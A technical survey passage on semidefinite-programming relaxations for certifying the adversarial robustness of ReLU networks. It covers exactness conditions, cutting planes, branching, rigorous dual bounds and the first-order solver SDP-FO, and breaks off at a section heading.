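To test whether a limit of this kind matters much on trained networks, Salman and colleagues solved the triangle relaxation exactly on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using more than 22 CPU-years of computation. They looked for the largest maximum-norm ball that contains no adversarial example. The exact solution gave a radius only slightly larger than Wong and Kolter's bound, which takes far less computation. The PGD attack's upper bound on that radius was 1.5 to 5 times larger. Some of this difference could come from the attack missing closer adversarial examples, but a wide gap also remained in cases where mixed-integer programming gave the exact robust error.

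The 2018 SDP lies outside the framework because the condition $P\succeq0$ constrains neurons jointly. Its bound of 2.414 in the two-neuron example gets past the barrier but still leaves a gap of 0.414.

### Zhang's hyperbola

Zhang asked when the relaxation has no gap at all. He studied a modified attack problem, which looks for the input closest to $\bar x$ whose output lies within $\rho$ of a chosen target $\hat z$:

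$$\min_x\ \|x-\bar x\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|f(x)-\hat z\|_2\le\rho .$$

Here $f$ is the network up to and including the last hidden layer. A half-space is the limit of larger and larger balls, so the usual problem of finding the closest misclassified input is the limit $\rho\to\infty$ with the target moving away at the same rate.

For a single neuron, the vector picture of the previous section applies again, and a true run of the network requires $\vec x$ and $\vec z$ to be multiples of $\vec e$. Zhang writes the ReLU condition as $z(z-x)\le0$, so $\vec z$ may lie anywhere in the solid ball with diameter from the origin to $\vec x$, not only on its surface. When the target lies above that ball, its distance from the ball is $\|\hat z\vec e-\vec x/2\|-\|\vec x\|/2$. Requiring this to be at most $\rho$ gives

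$$\|\vec x-2\hat z\vec e\|-\|\vec x\|\le2\rho .$$

Points whose distances to two fixed points differ by a constant form a hyperbola, so the SDP projects $\bar x\vec e$ onto a region bounded by a hyperbola with foci at the origin and $2\hat z\vec e$. If the nearest point in that region lies on the axis through $\vec e$, it corresponds to a real input and the relaxation is exact. Otherwise, the SDP's distance is too small.

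For $\hat z>\rho$, the projection stays on the axis exactly when $\hat z-\bar x<\hat z^2/\rho$, which means that the clean input is closer to the hyperbola's tip than the radius of curvature there. Zhang's theorem for one neuron also covers the remaining cases. It states that the relaxation is exact if and only if $\rho\ge|\hat z|$ or $\rho<\hat z/(1-\min\{0,\bar x/\hat z\})$. For $\bar x=-1$ and $\hat z=1$, the relaxation is exact when $\rho<\tfrac12$ or $\rho\ge1$, and loose in between. At $\rho=0.8$, the closest valid input is 0.2, at distance 1.2, but the SDP gives a distance of $\sqrt{1.08}\approx1.04$.

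Zhang calls the relaxation exact ("tight" in his wording) when the SDP has a unique solution and that solution has rank one. This is stricter than requiring a relaxation gap of zero. He requires uniqueness because an interior-point method converges to a solution of maximum rank, so it would not return a rank-one solution if other solutions existed.

For one hidden layer $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, he proved exactness under either of two conditions. The first is $\rho\ge\|\mathrm{ReLU}(W\bar x)-\hat z\|$, in which case the clean input already meets the target and the answer is zero. The second is the pair

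$$\rho<\frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)},\qquad \|W\bar x-\hat z\|_\infty<\frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\|W\|_2^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty ,$$

where $\hat z_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target. These are the "mild assumptions" of the paper's abstract, and for certification they are not so mild. Every neuron must have a positive target. $WW^\top$ must be invertible, which rules out layers with more neurons than inputs. And since $\kappa$ is never below 1, $\rho$ must be less than a quarter of $\hat z_{\min}$, whereas the usual attack problem sits at the opposite end, at $\rho\to\infty$. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the gap in the two-neuron example, which has one hidden layer but a linear objective and a box of inputs.

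The relaxation is rarely exact for networks with several layers. Zhang's example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$, which is the same function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. In the relaxation, however, the second layer replaces the ball around the target with a hyperbola, so vectors off the axis can be almost as short as those on it. For $\bar x<0$ and $0<\rho<\hat z$, the relaxation of the single ReLU is exact as long as $|\bar x|$ stays below $\hat z(\hat z-\rho)/\rho$, but for the double ReLU this threshold drops to $\hat z(\hat z-\rho)/(\hat z+\rho)$. With $\hat z=1$ and $\rho=\tfrac14$, the thresholds are 3 and 0.6. At $\bar x=-1$, the true distance is 1.75. The one-layer SDP returns this value, while the two-layer SDP returns about 1.69.

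Zhang tested this on MNIST networks, with 1,000 instances per setting, and counted a solution as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest. On a convolutional network, the success rate reached 100% for the first layer alone but was 0% for two or more layers. The 0% is weaker evidence than the 100% because the solver for this network was a local method. Zhang notes that it can miss an existing rank-one solution, although in his experience it did not.

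### Adding cuts

A cut is an extra inequality that every true run of the network satisfies but some spurious matrices violate. The simplest cut is the sloping side of the triangle, which removes the SDP's disadvantage on single neurons. For a neuron that is always on, the cut becomes $z\le x$ and forces $z=x$. It adds one linear inequality per neuron and requires an interval for each neuron's input before solving. It doesn't change the result in the two-neuron example, because the SDP's worst case has both outputs at about 1.21 and the triangle allows 1.5 there.

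Multiplying constraints together helps with that example. If two quantities are nonnegative, so is their product, and the lifted matrix already has entries for all products of two variables. This method, the reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT), comes from nonconvex optimisation, and Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio applied it to network SDPs in 2022. The outputs of the two ReLUs exceed their inputs by $r_1=z_1-x_1-x_2$ and $r_2=z_2-x_1+x_2$, which are both nonnegative. At the SDP's worst case, however, the lifted value of $r_1r_2$ is about $-0.21$. Requiring $r_1r_2\ge0$ lowers the bound on $z_1+z_2$ from 2.414 to $4/\sqrt3\approx2.309$.

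Products with the input bounds do more. Adding $(1+x_2)r_1\ge0$ and $(1-x_2)r_2\ge0$ to the original SDP brings the bound down to $\sqrt{10}-1\approx2.162$. The dual again supplies a proof that can be checked by hand, here with rounded multipliers:

$$\begin{aligned}
2.1625-z_1-z_2=\;&0.8\,(z_1+z_2-x_1-1.25)^2+0.8\,(z_1-z_2-1.625\,x_2)^2\\
&+0.8\,(1-x_1^2)+0.1125\,(1-x_2^2)\\
&+(1+x_2)\,r_1+(1-x_2)\,r_2-1.6\,(z_1r_1+z_2r_2).
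\end{aligned}$$

The last bracket is zero for a real network, and every other term on the right is nonnegative. Adding all other pairwise products of the ReLU inequalities and input bounds as constraints does not improve on $\sqrt{10}-1$, because the matrix that attains this value already satisfies them.

RLT leaves the size of $P$ unchanged, but the number of products grows with the square of the number of inequalities. The adversarially trained MNIST network from 2018 has 2,268 input bounds and ReLU inequalities, which give about 2.6 million products. Lan and colleagues therefore add the products in stages. Another reason to limit them in deep networks is that redundant bounds can make the SDP harder to solve reliably.

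Ma and Sojoudi's sequential method, from 2020, derives cuts from the solution that the solver has just returned. For any linear combination $t$ of the network's variables, let $m$ be the value that $P$ assigns to $t$ and $q$ the value it assigns to $t^2$. The condition $P\succeq0$ guarantees $q\ge m^2$. A true run satisfies $q=m^2$, but the missing inequality $q\le m^2$ is not convex. If $t$ lies in $[\alpha,\beta]$, one can split this range at a point $\theta$ and use a straight line above the parabola on each piece:

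$$q\le(\alpha+\theta)\,m-\alpha\theta\quad\text{or}\quad q\le(\theta+\beta)\,m-\theta\beta .$$

Every actual run of the network satisfies at least one of the two cases, so a linear inequality that holds in both is a valid cut for the original problem. The method adds such a cut, solves the SDP again, and picks a new combination $t$ from the new solution. Each round requires solving another SDP and an auxiliary problem to find the cut, and the gap shrinks only over repeated rounds.

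### Branching

Branching keeps the two cases apart by dividing the problem into pieces, solving a relaxation on each, and taking the worst bound. If the verifier splits the inputs of the two-neuron example at $x_2=0$, the square $x_2^2$ can be at most $|x_2|$ in each half, where before it could be as large as 1, and the bound falls to about 2.192. If it instead splits the first neuron into its on and off cases, the worse of the two bounds is 2.309. Splitting both neurons leaves four linear programs and gives the exact answer, 2.

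| Method | Problems solved | Bound on $z_1+z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle relaxation | 1 | 3 |
| 2018 SDP, with or without triangle cuts | 1 | 2.414 |
| SDP with $r_1r_2\ge0$ | 1 | 2.309 |
| SDP, split on one neuron | 2 | 2.309 |
| SDP, inputs split at $x_2=0$ | 2 | 2.192 |
| SDP with all pairwise products | 1 | 2.162 |
| Linear programs, split on both neurons | 4 | 2 |

Each round of splitting can double the number of pieces. Ten rounds could produce 1,024 pieces, which would take almost 18 days to process if each took 25 minutes, as each image did with the 2018 SDP. Leading verifiers therefore tend to branch with linear bounds, which are fast to compute. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, describe this as what modern tools fall back on by default, and argue instead for a relaxation tight enough to need no branching.

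### An exact convex program

A convex relaxation with no gap exists, at least in theory. Brown and colleagues, who traced the relaxation gap to terms that cancel, found it in 2022. It describes each neuron by two nonnegative numbers, the output $z$ and its excess $r=z-s$ over the neuron's input $s$, so that the ReLU becomes $s=z-r$ with $zr=0$. The lifted matrix $P$ is then built from nonnegative variables only. An ordinary SDP allows any matrix $V$ in $P=VV^\top$, but this formulation requires a $V$ without negative entries. A matrix $P$ that can be written this way is called completely positive.

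This change removes the cancellation. Each column of $V$ contributes one term to $P$, and the product $zr$ is now nonnegative in every term. If the products add up to zero, each of them is zero, so every term satisfies the ReLU equation. Each term also satisfies the linear equations, provided the program also contains their squares, because squared errors that add up to zero must each be zero. With a bounded input set, $P$ is then a weighted average of true runs, and its objective value cannot be lower than the smallest true margin. The spurious matrix from the previous section, which assigned the output $\tfrac12$ to the input 0, used a term with $x=1$, $z=\tfrac12$ and $r=-\tfrac12$. The new condition forbids this negative value of $r$.

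The completely positive program is convex but still hard to solve. As Zhang and colleagues explain, even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The difficulty of verification, which appears in mixed-integer programming as a search over on/off patterns, is contained here in the cone constraint.

A hierarchy of SDPs due to Parrilo approximates the cone from outside. Its cheapest level keeps two properties of a completely positive matrix: it is positive semidefinite, and none of its entries is negative. This is the doubly nonnegative relaxation, and its value lies between those of the other two programs:

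$$\gamma^\star=\text{completely positive}\;\ge\;\text{doubly nonnegative}\;\ge\;\text{2018 SDP}.$$

The entries are products of nonnegative quantities, so requiring them to be nonnegative imposes all the RLT products at once. Brown and colleagues tested this condition by removing it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the relative errors then ranged from $10^2$ to $10^4$, which made entrywise nonnegativity one of the most important constraints in the formulation.

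The doubly nonnegative relaxation is often exact on small networks. Zhang and colleagues compared methods on 100 ReLU networks, and their low-rank solver for this relaxation matched the mixed-integer optimum in 95% of instances. The relaxation is not always exact, since it gives $\sqrt{10}-1$ for the two-neuron example. It also takes a lot of computation, because splitting every input and neuron in two and adding slack variables for the input bounds enlarges the matrix for the 2018 MNIST network from 1,135 rows to more than 3,800, with a sign condition on every entry. Interior-point solvers cannot handle this at practical sizes.

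### Exactness of DeepSDP

In an April 2025 preprint, Azuma and colleagues gave three results showing that, under certain conditions, DeepSDP is exact for networks with one hidden layer without extra constraints. All three omit the pairwise inequalities and the intervals on hidden neurons, and concern linear bounds on the outputs. To extend the results from the lifted SDP to DeepSDP itself, they also need the two optimal values to be equal.

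The first result concerns one neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b)$, with $x$ in an interval of radius $\rho$ centred at $\bar x$. DeepSDP is exact if $\bar x+b\ge0$, that is, if the neuron is not off at the centre. This condition is not necessary, since the one-neuron formula of the previous section shows that the bound on the largest output is exact whenever $\bar x+b\ge-\rho/2$. Below that threshold, if $x+b$ can still be positive, the bound is $\rho^2/(4|\bar x+b|)$, which is too high.

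The second result covers a hidden layer with any weights whose inputs lie in a Euclidean ball, and the preprint claims exactness there with no further condition. That cannot be right as stated. In one dimension a ball is an interval, and for $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-1.8,\,0.2]$ the matrix

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.175&0.3125\\-0.175&0.64&0.25\\0.3125&0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

satisfies every constraint of the relaxation, yet it has $z=0.3125$ when the true maximum is 0.2. The proof goes wrong where it projects the output vectors onto the axis and keeps certain coefficients fixed, although these depend on the vectors being projected. The conclusion does hold in some cases. If the inputs of the two-neuron example range over the disc $x_1^2+x_2^2\le1$ instead of the square, the SDP's bound on $z_1+z_2$ is exactly 2.

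The third result is for a box of inputs and requires the weight matrix to be the identity. Each neuron then has its own single input, so the problem splits into a separate problem for each neuron. The theorem as printed omits the condition $\bar x_j+b_j\ge0$ for each neuron, but its proof relies on it. Without this condition, the interval $[-1.8,\,0.2]$ is again a counterexample.

### Sums of squares of order 2

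The hand-checkable proofs so far multiply the ReLU equations by constants. A sum-of-squares relaxation of order 2 also allows polynomial multipliers, as long as no term exceeds degree four. Each inequality may be multiplied by a sum of squares and each equation by any polynomial. For one neuron on $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$, put $A=z/u$ and $B=(z-x)/|l|$, so that the ReLU equation is $AB=0$. Then, up to multiples of $AB$,

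$$1-A-B=(1-A-B)^2+A(1-A)^2+B(1-B)^2+A^2\,\frac{u-x}{u}+B^2\,\frac{x-l}{|l|}.$$

The right-hand side cannot be negative, and $1-A-B\ge0$ is the sloping side of the triangle. The order-2 relaxation therefore contains the triangle cut. It also fixes the single-neuron failure above, lowering the bound on $[-1.8,\,0.2]$ from 0.3125 to 0.2.

Applied to a whole network, order 2 is hopelessly large. The 2018 MNIST network has 1,134 inputs and hidden neurons, which give 644,680 monomials of degree at most two and a matrix with that many rows. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, avoid this by giving small groups of neurons separate certificates and adding them up. They prove that the sum is exact for one hidden layer and a box of inputs under these hypotheses:

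- Each undecided neuron (one that can be on or off within the box) shares inputs with at most one other undecided neuron.
- If two undecided neurons share inputs, their weights on the shared inputs are proportional.
- Whatever values the shared inputs take, each of the two neurons can still be pushed both on and off by inputs that it does not share.
- An undecided neuron that shares no inputs meets one of the group's earlier conditions for single neurons.
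- For each pair, the part of the objective that is linear in the inputs depends only on the combinations that enter the two neurons: one private combination for each and one shared.

The second hypothesis reduces the link between two neurons to one number $t$. Azuma and colleagues show that the convex hull of the pair's behaviour is determined by the two extreme values of $t$, and that each inequality describing this hull involves only one of the neurons. Certificates for single neurons then suffice. The proof takes these certificates from the group's earlier work and needs them to cover a neuron with two inputs and every linear objective. The April 2025 preprint states less than that, so confidence in the theorem depends on whether the step taken from the earlier work holds.

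The paper's worked example has four inputs and four hidden neurons, and its true maximum is $13/2$. MOSEK computed the order-2 certificate for the linked pair with a coefficient error of $1.49\times10^{-8}$, which is good numerical support but not an exact identity. The hypotheses exclude the two-neuron example, whose neurons share both inputs with weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. They also exclude most image classifiers with a fully connected first layer, because any two undecided neurons in that layer share inputs.

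## Bounds taken from the dual, 2020

However tight a relaxation is, the optimal value that a solver prints is not yet a proof of robustness. By weak duality, the value of a feasible $X$ lies on the wrong side of $p^\star$ to serve as a certified bound. The $X$ that a solver returns also violates the constraints slightly, so its value may lie on either side.

A feasible $y$ gives a valid lower bound, and *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses this fact to build its certificates for linear relaxations. For an SDP, however, a floating-point solver often returns a $y$ for which $S=C-\sum_k y_kA_k$ has a slightly negative eigenvalue, so weak duality does not apply.

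Jansson, Chaykin and Keil, in *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, use a three-by-three example to show how misleading the values reported by the solver SDPT3 can be. They chose its parameters at or near the point where strict feasibility fails. In one version the optimal value is exactly 0, but SDPT3 reported a primal value of $-0.992$ and a dual value of $-0.984$. In another, no feasible $y$ has a value above $-1$, but the reported dual value was $-0.9936$. In a third, the primal constraints contradict each other, but SDPT3 reported 28.2 and 142.9. The solver ended normally and without a warning all three times.

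### A bound from any multipliers

A correction term turns any $y$ into a valid bound, provided that every feasible $P$ has trace at most some known number $R$. Let $\lambda=\min(0,\lambda_{\min}(S))$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. Then $S-\lambda I$ has no negative eigenvalue, and for every feasible $P$

$$\mathrm{tr}(CP)=b^\top y+\mathrm{tr}(SP)=b^\top y+\mathrm{tr}\big((S-\lambda I)P\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(P)\;\ge\; b^\top y+\lambda R .$$

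The middle term is nonnegative because both of its matrices are positive semidefinite. The last term is at least $\lambda R$ because $\lambda\le0$ and $\mathrm{tr}(P)\le R$. Hence

$$p^\star\;\ge\; b^\top y+R\,\min\big(0,\lambda_{\min}(C-\textstyle\sum_k y_kA_k)\big)\qquad\text{for every } y .$$

If $y$ is feasible, the correction is zero and the formula reduces to weak duality. Otherwise, the bound drops by $R$ times the size of the violation. Jansson and colleagues proved a version for $s\times s$ matrices $P$ whose largest eigenvalue is at most $\bar\rho$, with $s\bar\rho$ in place of $R$. The 2018 gradient certificate also used this kind of bound, for a matrix whose diagonal entries are at most 1.

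In certification problems, the interval constraints already give a value for $R$. If a variable lies in $[l,u]$, the constraint keeps its diagonal entry in $P$ at or below $\max(l^2,u^2)$. With an interval for every input and neuron, $R=1+\sum_i\max(l_i^2,u_i^2)$ is large enough.

Inequality constraints change little. Write them as $\mathrm{tr}(B_jP)\ge h_j$ and give each a multiplier $\eta_j\ge0$. With $S=C-\sum_k y_kA_k-\sum_j\eta_jB_j$, the same steps give

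$$p^\star\;\ge\; b^\top y+h^\top\eta+R\,\min(0,\lambda_{\min}(S)).$$

If the solver returns a slightly negative $\eta_j$, one can set it to zero before forming $S$, and the eigenvalue term accounts for any effect on $S$.

### Making the computed bound rigorous

The formula is exact, but evaluating it on a computer introduces rounding errors. Jansson and colleagues therefore use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval and rounds its ends outwards so that the true result always lies inside. They compute $S$ with it, find a number $d$ guaranteed to be at most $\lambda_{\min}(S)$, and evaluate the bound with downward rounding.

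One way to find $d$ is to use a Cholesky factorisation, which writes a positive definite matrix as $LL^\top$ with $L$ triangular. One can choose $d_0$ slightly below the computed smallest eigenvalue of $S$ and factorise $S-d_0I$ in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The product $LL^\top$ will not match $S-d_0I$ exactly, but interval arithmetic can bound the absolute row sums of the difference by some number $e$. Since $LL^\top$ has no negative eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}(S)\ge d_0-e$ regardless of the rounding errors in the factorisation.

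For $m$ constraints on an $s\times s$ matrix, forming $S$ takes on the order of $ms^2$ operations and bounding its smallest eigenvalue takes on the order of $s^3$. This takes little time compared with solving the SDP. Jansson and colleagues obtained a rigorous lower bound for all 85 problems they tested from SDPLIB, a public test collection, and the median extra time was 4.5% of the solver's time. One of their largest problems had a matrix with 1,001 rows, close to the 1,135 rows for the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2018. Solving it took 3,688 seconds, and computing the lower bound took another 45.

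Without a cap on $P$, the correction term is unavailable, so $y$ itself must be feasible. Jansson and colleagues then replace $C$ with $C-\epsilon I$ and solve again, increasing $\epsilon$ until the new multipliers pass the test for the original problem. This can take longer than the first solve, but it is never necessary for problems with known intervals.

Several extensions also check a solver's output afterwards. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) covers general conic programs, and *VSDP* (Härter, Jansson and Lange, 2012) describes a toolbox that accepts problems mixing matrix conditions and ordinary inequalities. The derivation does not use strict feasibility, and in *Termination and Verification for Ill-Posed Semidefinite Programming Problems*, Jansson (2005) used a boundedness condition to verify bounds for problems that are not strictly feasible.

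### A certificate checked by hand

The two-neuron network, with $z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, shows what happens when the multipliers are poorly chosen. Give both ReLU equations the same multiplier $t>0$, and the two input bounds the multipliers $(1+t)/2$ and $t/2$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
1+t+\tfrac1{2t}-z_1-z_2=\;&\tfrac12(x_1-1)^2+\tfrac t2\big(z_1+z_2-x_1-\tfrac1t\big)^2+\tfrac t2\,(x_2-z_1+z_2)^2\\
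&+\tfrac{1+t}2\,(1-x_1^2)+\tfrac t2\,(1-x_2^2)\\
&-t\,\big[z_1(z_1-x_1-x_2)+z_2(z_2-x_1+x_2)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The constants on the right add up to $1+t+\frac1{2t}$, the linear terms to $-z_1-z_2$, and all the quadratic terms cancel. The earlier certificate for this network was the case $t=0.7$, and the same reasoning now gives

$$z_1+z_2\le 1+t+\frac1{2t}\qquad\text{for every } t>0 .$$

For the margin $2.5-z_1-z_2$, $t=0.8$ gives a bound of 2.425 on the sum $z_1+z_2$, which proves that the margin is at least 0.075. With $t=1$ the bound on the sum is 2.5, so the proven margin is 0, which is not enough to certify. Any $t$ strictly between 0.5 and 1 proves a positive margin, and the best choice, $t=1/\sqrt2$, reaches the SDP's optimum of $1+\sqrt2$. A poor choice of $t$ still gives a valid bound, but it may be too loose to be useful, as with the bound of 6.1 at $t=0.1$.

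The eigenvalue correction matters when a solver reports a bound that its multipliers do not prove. Suppose a solver returns the multipliers for $t=0.8$ but reports a bound of 0.08 instead of 0.075. The first diagonal entry of $S$ is then too small by 0.005, and the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is about $-0.0011$. The ReLU equations limit the two output entries on the diagonal of $P$ to a total of 4, so $R=1+2+4=7$. The corrected bound is $0.08-7\times0.0011\approx0.072$. This is slightly weaker than the 0.075 that the multipliers can prove, but it can be computed without locating the error.

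### The first-order method of 2020

Since any multipliers give a valid bound, a verifier can search for ones that give a tight bound, using the gradient methods used to train neural networks. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues built a solver this way, called SDP-FO (for "first-order"), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*. "Verification-agnostic" means nobody trained the network to be easy to certify. SDP-FO works only with the dual and never stores a lifted matrix.

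1. **Intervals.** A fast method computes an interval for every neuron's output.
2. **Rescaling.** Each input or output $v\in[l,u]$ becomes $v=\frac{l+u}2+\frac{u-l}2\,w$ with $w\in[-1,1]$. For $N$ variables, every diagonal entry of the lifted matrix is now at most 1, so $R=N+1$.
3. **The dual function.** SDP-FO writes the ReLU equation as $z(z-s)\le0$, where $s$ is the neuron's input. For a real network this is equivalent, given the other two ReLU constraints. All multipliers $\eta$ are then nonnegative. Subtracting the weighted constraints from the margin leaves a quadratic function $a(\eta)+g(\eta)^\top w+\frac12w^\top H(\eta)w$. With extra multipliers $\kappa_i\ge0$ for the constraints that no diagonal entry exceeds 1, and with the paper's signs reversed to match a minimum margin, the bound is

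$$F(\eta,\kappa)=a(\eta)-\tfrac12\sum_i\kappa_i+\tfrac{N+1}2\,\min\big(0,\lambda_{\min}(M(\eta)+\mathrm{diag}(\kappa))\big),\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&g^\top\\ g&H\end{pmatrix}.$$

4. **Starting point.** The solver sets $\eta=0$ and uses a formula for the best matching $\kappa$. The first bound is then $a-\sum_i|g_i|$, which is what the intervals alone give.
5. **Improvement.** For a unit eigenvector $v$ of the smallest eigenvalue, that eigenvalue equals $v^\top(M+\mathrm{diag}(\kappa))v$. Holding $v$ fixed and differentiating this expression gives a direction in which to move the multipliers. The solver takes a step with a standard training optimiser, sets negative multipliers to zero, and repeats.
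6. **Final check.** A full eigenvalue computation replaces the approximation from the last step, and the solver reports the resulting value of $F$.

The $\kappa_i$ for the inputs and neurons are redundant, since there is an optimal solution in which they are all zero. But they help in the early steps, when any negative eigenvalue of $M$ would otherwise enter the bound multiplied by $(N+1)/2$.

To find $v$, SDP-FO uses the Lanczos algorithm, which approximates an eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the matrix. Automatic differentiation, the standard tool for computing network gradients, gives each product with roughly twice the computation of one forward and one backward pass. Memory therefore grows in proportion to the number of neurons times the number of Lanczos iterations. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that an interior-point solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory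 for a network with 10,000 activations.

The final check is essential because the Lanczos estimate can make the bound too optimistic. For any unit vector $v$, $v^\top(M+\mathrm{diag}(\kappa))v$ is at least the smallest eigenvalue, so an inexact $v$ can only overestimate that eigenvalue. On one convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the unchecked bound was too optimistic by 0.14 on average, while the checked bound and the result of the PGD attack differed by 0.60. A Lanczos run took about 0.1 seconds and the full computation about 5 minutes, so the full computation is practical once at the end but not at every step.

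The full computation does not stop early, but it still has rounding error. With 10,000 activations, the formula multiplies an error in the eigenvalue by about 5,000, so an error of $10^{-5}$ would shift the bound by 0.05. Double precision normally keeps the error far smaller, but Dathathri and colleagues do not bound it. An interval check like the one above would complete the proof, provided the intervals from the first step are also sound. Even then, the proof applies only to the network in exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) address rounding inside the deployed network.

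### What it certified

Dathathri and colleagues tested fully connected networks with about 1,000 activations, including the three from 2018, and two convolutional designs. The smaller convolutional design has about 10,000 activations and 200,000 weights, and the larger has about 20,000 activations and 2 million weights. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and the method certifies. Accuracy under the PGD attack is an upper bound on verified accuracy. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

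| Network | Under PGD | SDP-FO | Interior-point SDP, 2018 | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient-trained | 86.4% | 85.2% | 80% | 39.5% |
| MNIST, LP-trained | 81.2% | 80.2% | 80% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 93.4% | 91.0% | 82% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional | 95.2% | 87.8% | – | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | 53.0% | 39.6% | too large | 5.8% |
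| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 64.0% | 32.8% | too large | 2.2% |

All columns use the same 500 test images except the interior-point figures, which come from the 2018 paper. The linear baseline also differs from that paper's linear baseline, which certified no images on the adversarially trained network.

Most of the rise from 82% to 91% on that network came from better intervals, not the new solver. SDP-FO certified 83.0% with the interval arithmetic of 2018 and 91.2% with intervals from CROWN, a method that passes linear bounds through the layers. Dathathri and colleagues also ran the interior-point solver MOSEK on the same relaxation for ten images. On average, SDP-FO's bound was 0.10 worse than MOSEK's, and MOSEK's was 0.80 away from the margin the PGD attack reached. Stopping the optimisation early therefore loosened the bound only slightly on this network. Most of the gap between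 SDP-FO's bound and the attack's margin came from the relaxation or from the attack missing worse inputs.

SDP-FO produced results for convolutional networks, which interior-point solvers could not handle at all, but it failed to certify many images that survived the attack. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, it certified about half of those images. On the smaller MNIST network, trained and tested with changes of 0.3 per pixel, it certified 43.4% of images, while 80.0% survived the attack. Dathathri and colleagues report that the gap between certified and attack accuracy kept growing with network size in preliminary experiments.

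The training radius also affects the comparison. When the smaller CIFAR-10 design was trained on adversarial examples with changes of up to 2.2/255 and tested at 2/255, the linear relaxation certified 5.8% and SDP-FO 39.6%. Training at 4.4/255 nearly closed the gap, with 38.9% for the linear relaxation and 40.0% for SDP-FO, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 68.7% to 56.4%.

The dual also handles properties that are not linear in the outputs. Dathathri and colleagues certified the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a short code into an image, by bounding the squared difference between its output and the original image for all nearby codes. The lifted matrix represents squares directly, whereas a linear program must first relax them. SDP-FO certified the decoder against changes to the code about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could.

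Running time remained a practical limit. On one graphics processor, the solver took up to 15 minutes on a fully connected instance and up to 3 hours on a convolutional one, with 15,000 to 150,000 steps depending on the network. But every step yields usable multipliers, so the solver can stop as soon as a checked bound is positive. Most instances finished early.

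## Smaller and cheaper programs, 2021 to 2026

SDP-FO never stores the lifted matrix, but it can still take hours on one image. Other researchers have tried to shrink the program itself by splitting the matrix into blocks, replacing it with a thin factor, or keeping only a small part of the condition $P\succeq0$.

### Splitting the matrix by layers

In the 2018 relaxation, most entries of $P$, such as the products of inputs with neurons in the second hidden layer, are constrained only by $P\succeq0$. The ReLU equations involve products of neurons in consecutive layers and squares of single neurons, and the interval constraints involve only squares. The dual matrix $S$ has the same pattern. Chiu and Zhang (2023) write it out in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, and its only nonzero blocks are the first row and column,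 the diagonal blocks and the blocks that link each layer to the next.

In 2021 Batten, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Zheng turned this structure into a layer-based relaxation, to which they also added linear cuts. In place of one large matrix, a layer-based program has a smaller one for each pair of consecutive layers,

$$P_i\succeq0\quad\text{for the variables }(1,x_i,x_{i+1}),\qquad i=0,\dots,L-1,$$

and it requires neighbouring matrices to agree where they overlap. $P_0$ and $P_1$, for example, both contain the entries for $x_1$ and for all products of two entries of $x_1$.

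The split does not loosen the bound. A positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products, so $P_0$ comes from a set of vectors for $1$, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and $P_1$ from a set for $1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The vectors for $1$ and $x_1$ have the same inner products in both sets, so rotating one set makes them coincide. The inner products between the vectors for $x_0$ and $x_2$ then fill in the missing block. Repeating this step layer by layer rebuilds a full matrix $P\succeq0$ with the same objective value.

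Grone, Johnson, Sá and Wolkowicz proved in 1984 that this kind of gluing works for every chordal pattern. The pattern here is a graph with a vertex for each row of $P$ and an edge between any two rows that appear together in some $P_i$. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge joining two vertices that are not consecutive on the cycle.

The argument fails if the relaxation also constrains products between distant layers, because no block contains them. DeepSDP constrains such products through its inequalities for pairs of neurons in different layers, and the doubly nonnegative relaxation does so by requiring every matrix entry to be nonnegative. A program also becomes looser if its blocks have to agree only on $x_1$ and not on the products of the entries of $x_1$. Triangle cuts use no products, so they can be included in the split.

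The savings from the split depend on the shape of the network. The table compares the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2018 with a deep, narrow network of similar size.

| Network | Rows of $P$ | Rows of the blocks | Equations that make blocks agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 inputs, hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 | 1,135 | 985, 301, 151 | 25,450 |
| 50 inputs, 20 hidden layers of 50 | 1,051 | 101 (20 blocks) | 25,175 |

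Factorising an $s\times s$ matrix takes on the order of $s^3$ operations. By this measure, the split reduces the work by about a third on the MNIST network, whose 784 pixels stay together in one block, and by a factor of 56 on the deep one. The extra equations offset part of this reduction, because an interior-point solver must also factorise a system with one row per constraint. The unsplit MNIST program has only about 2,100 constraints.

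### Low-rank factorisation

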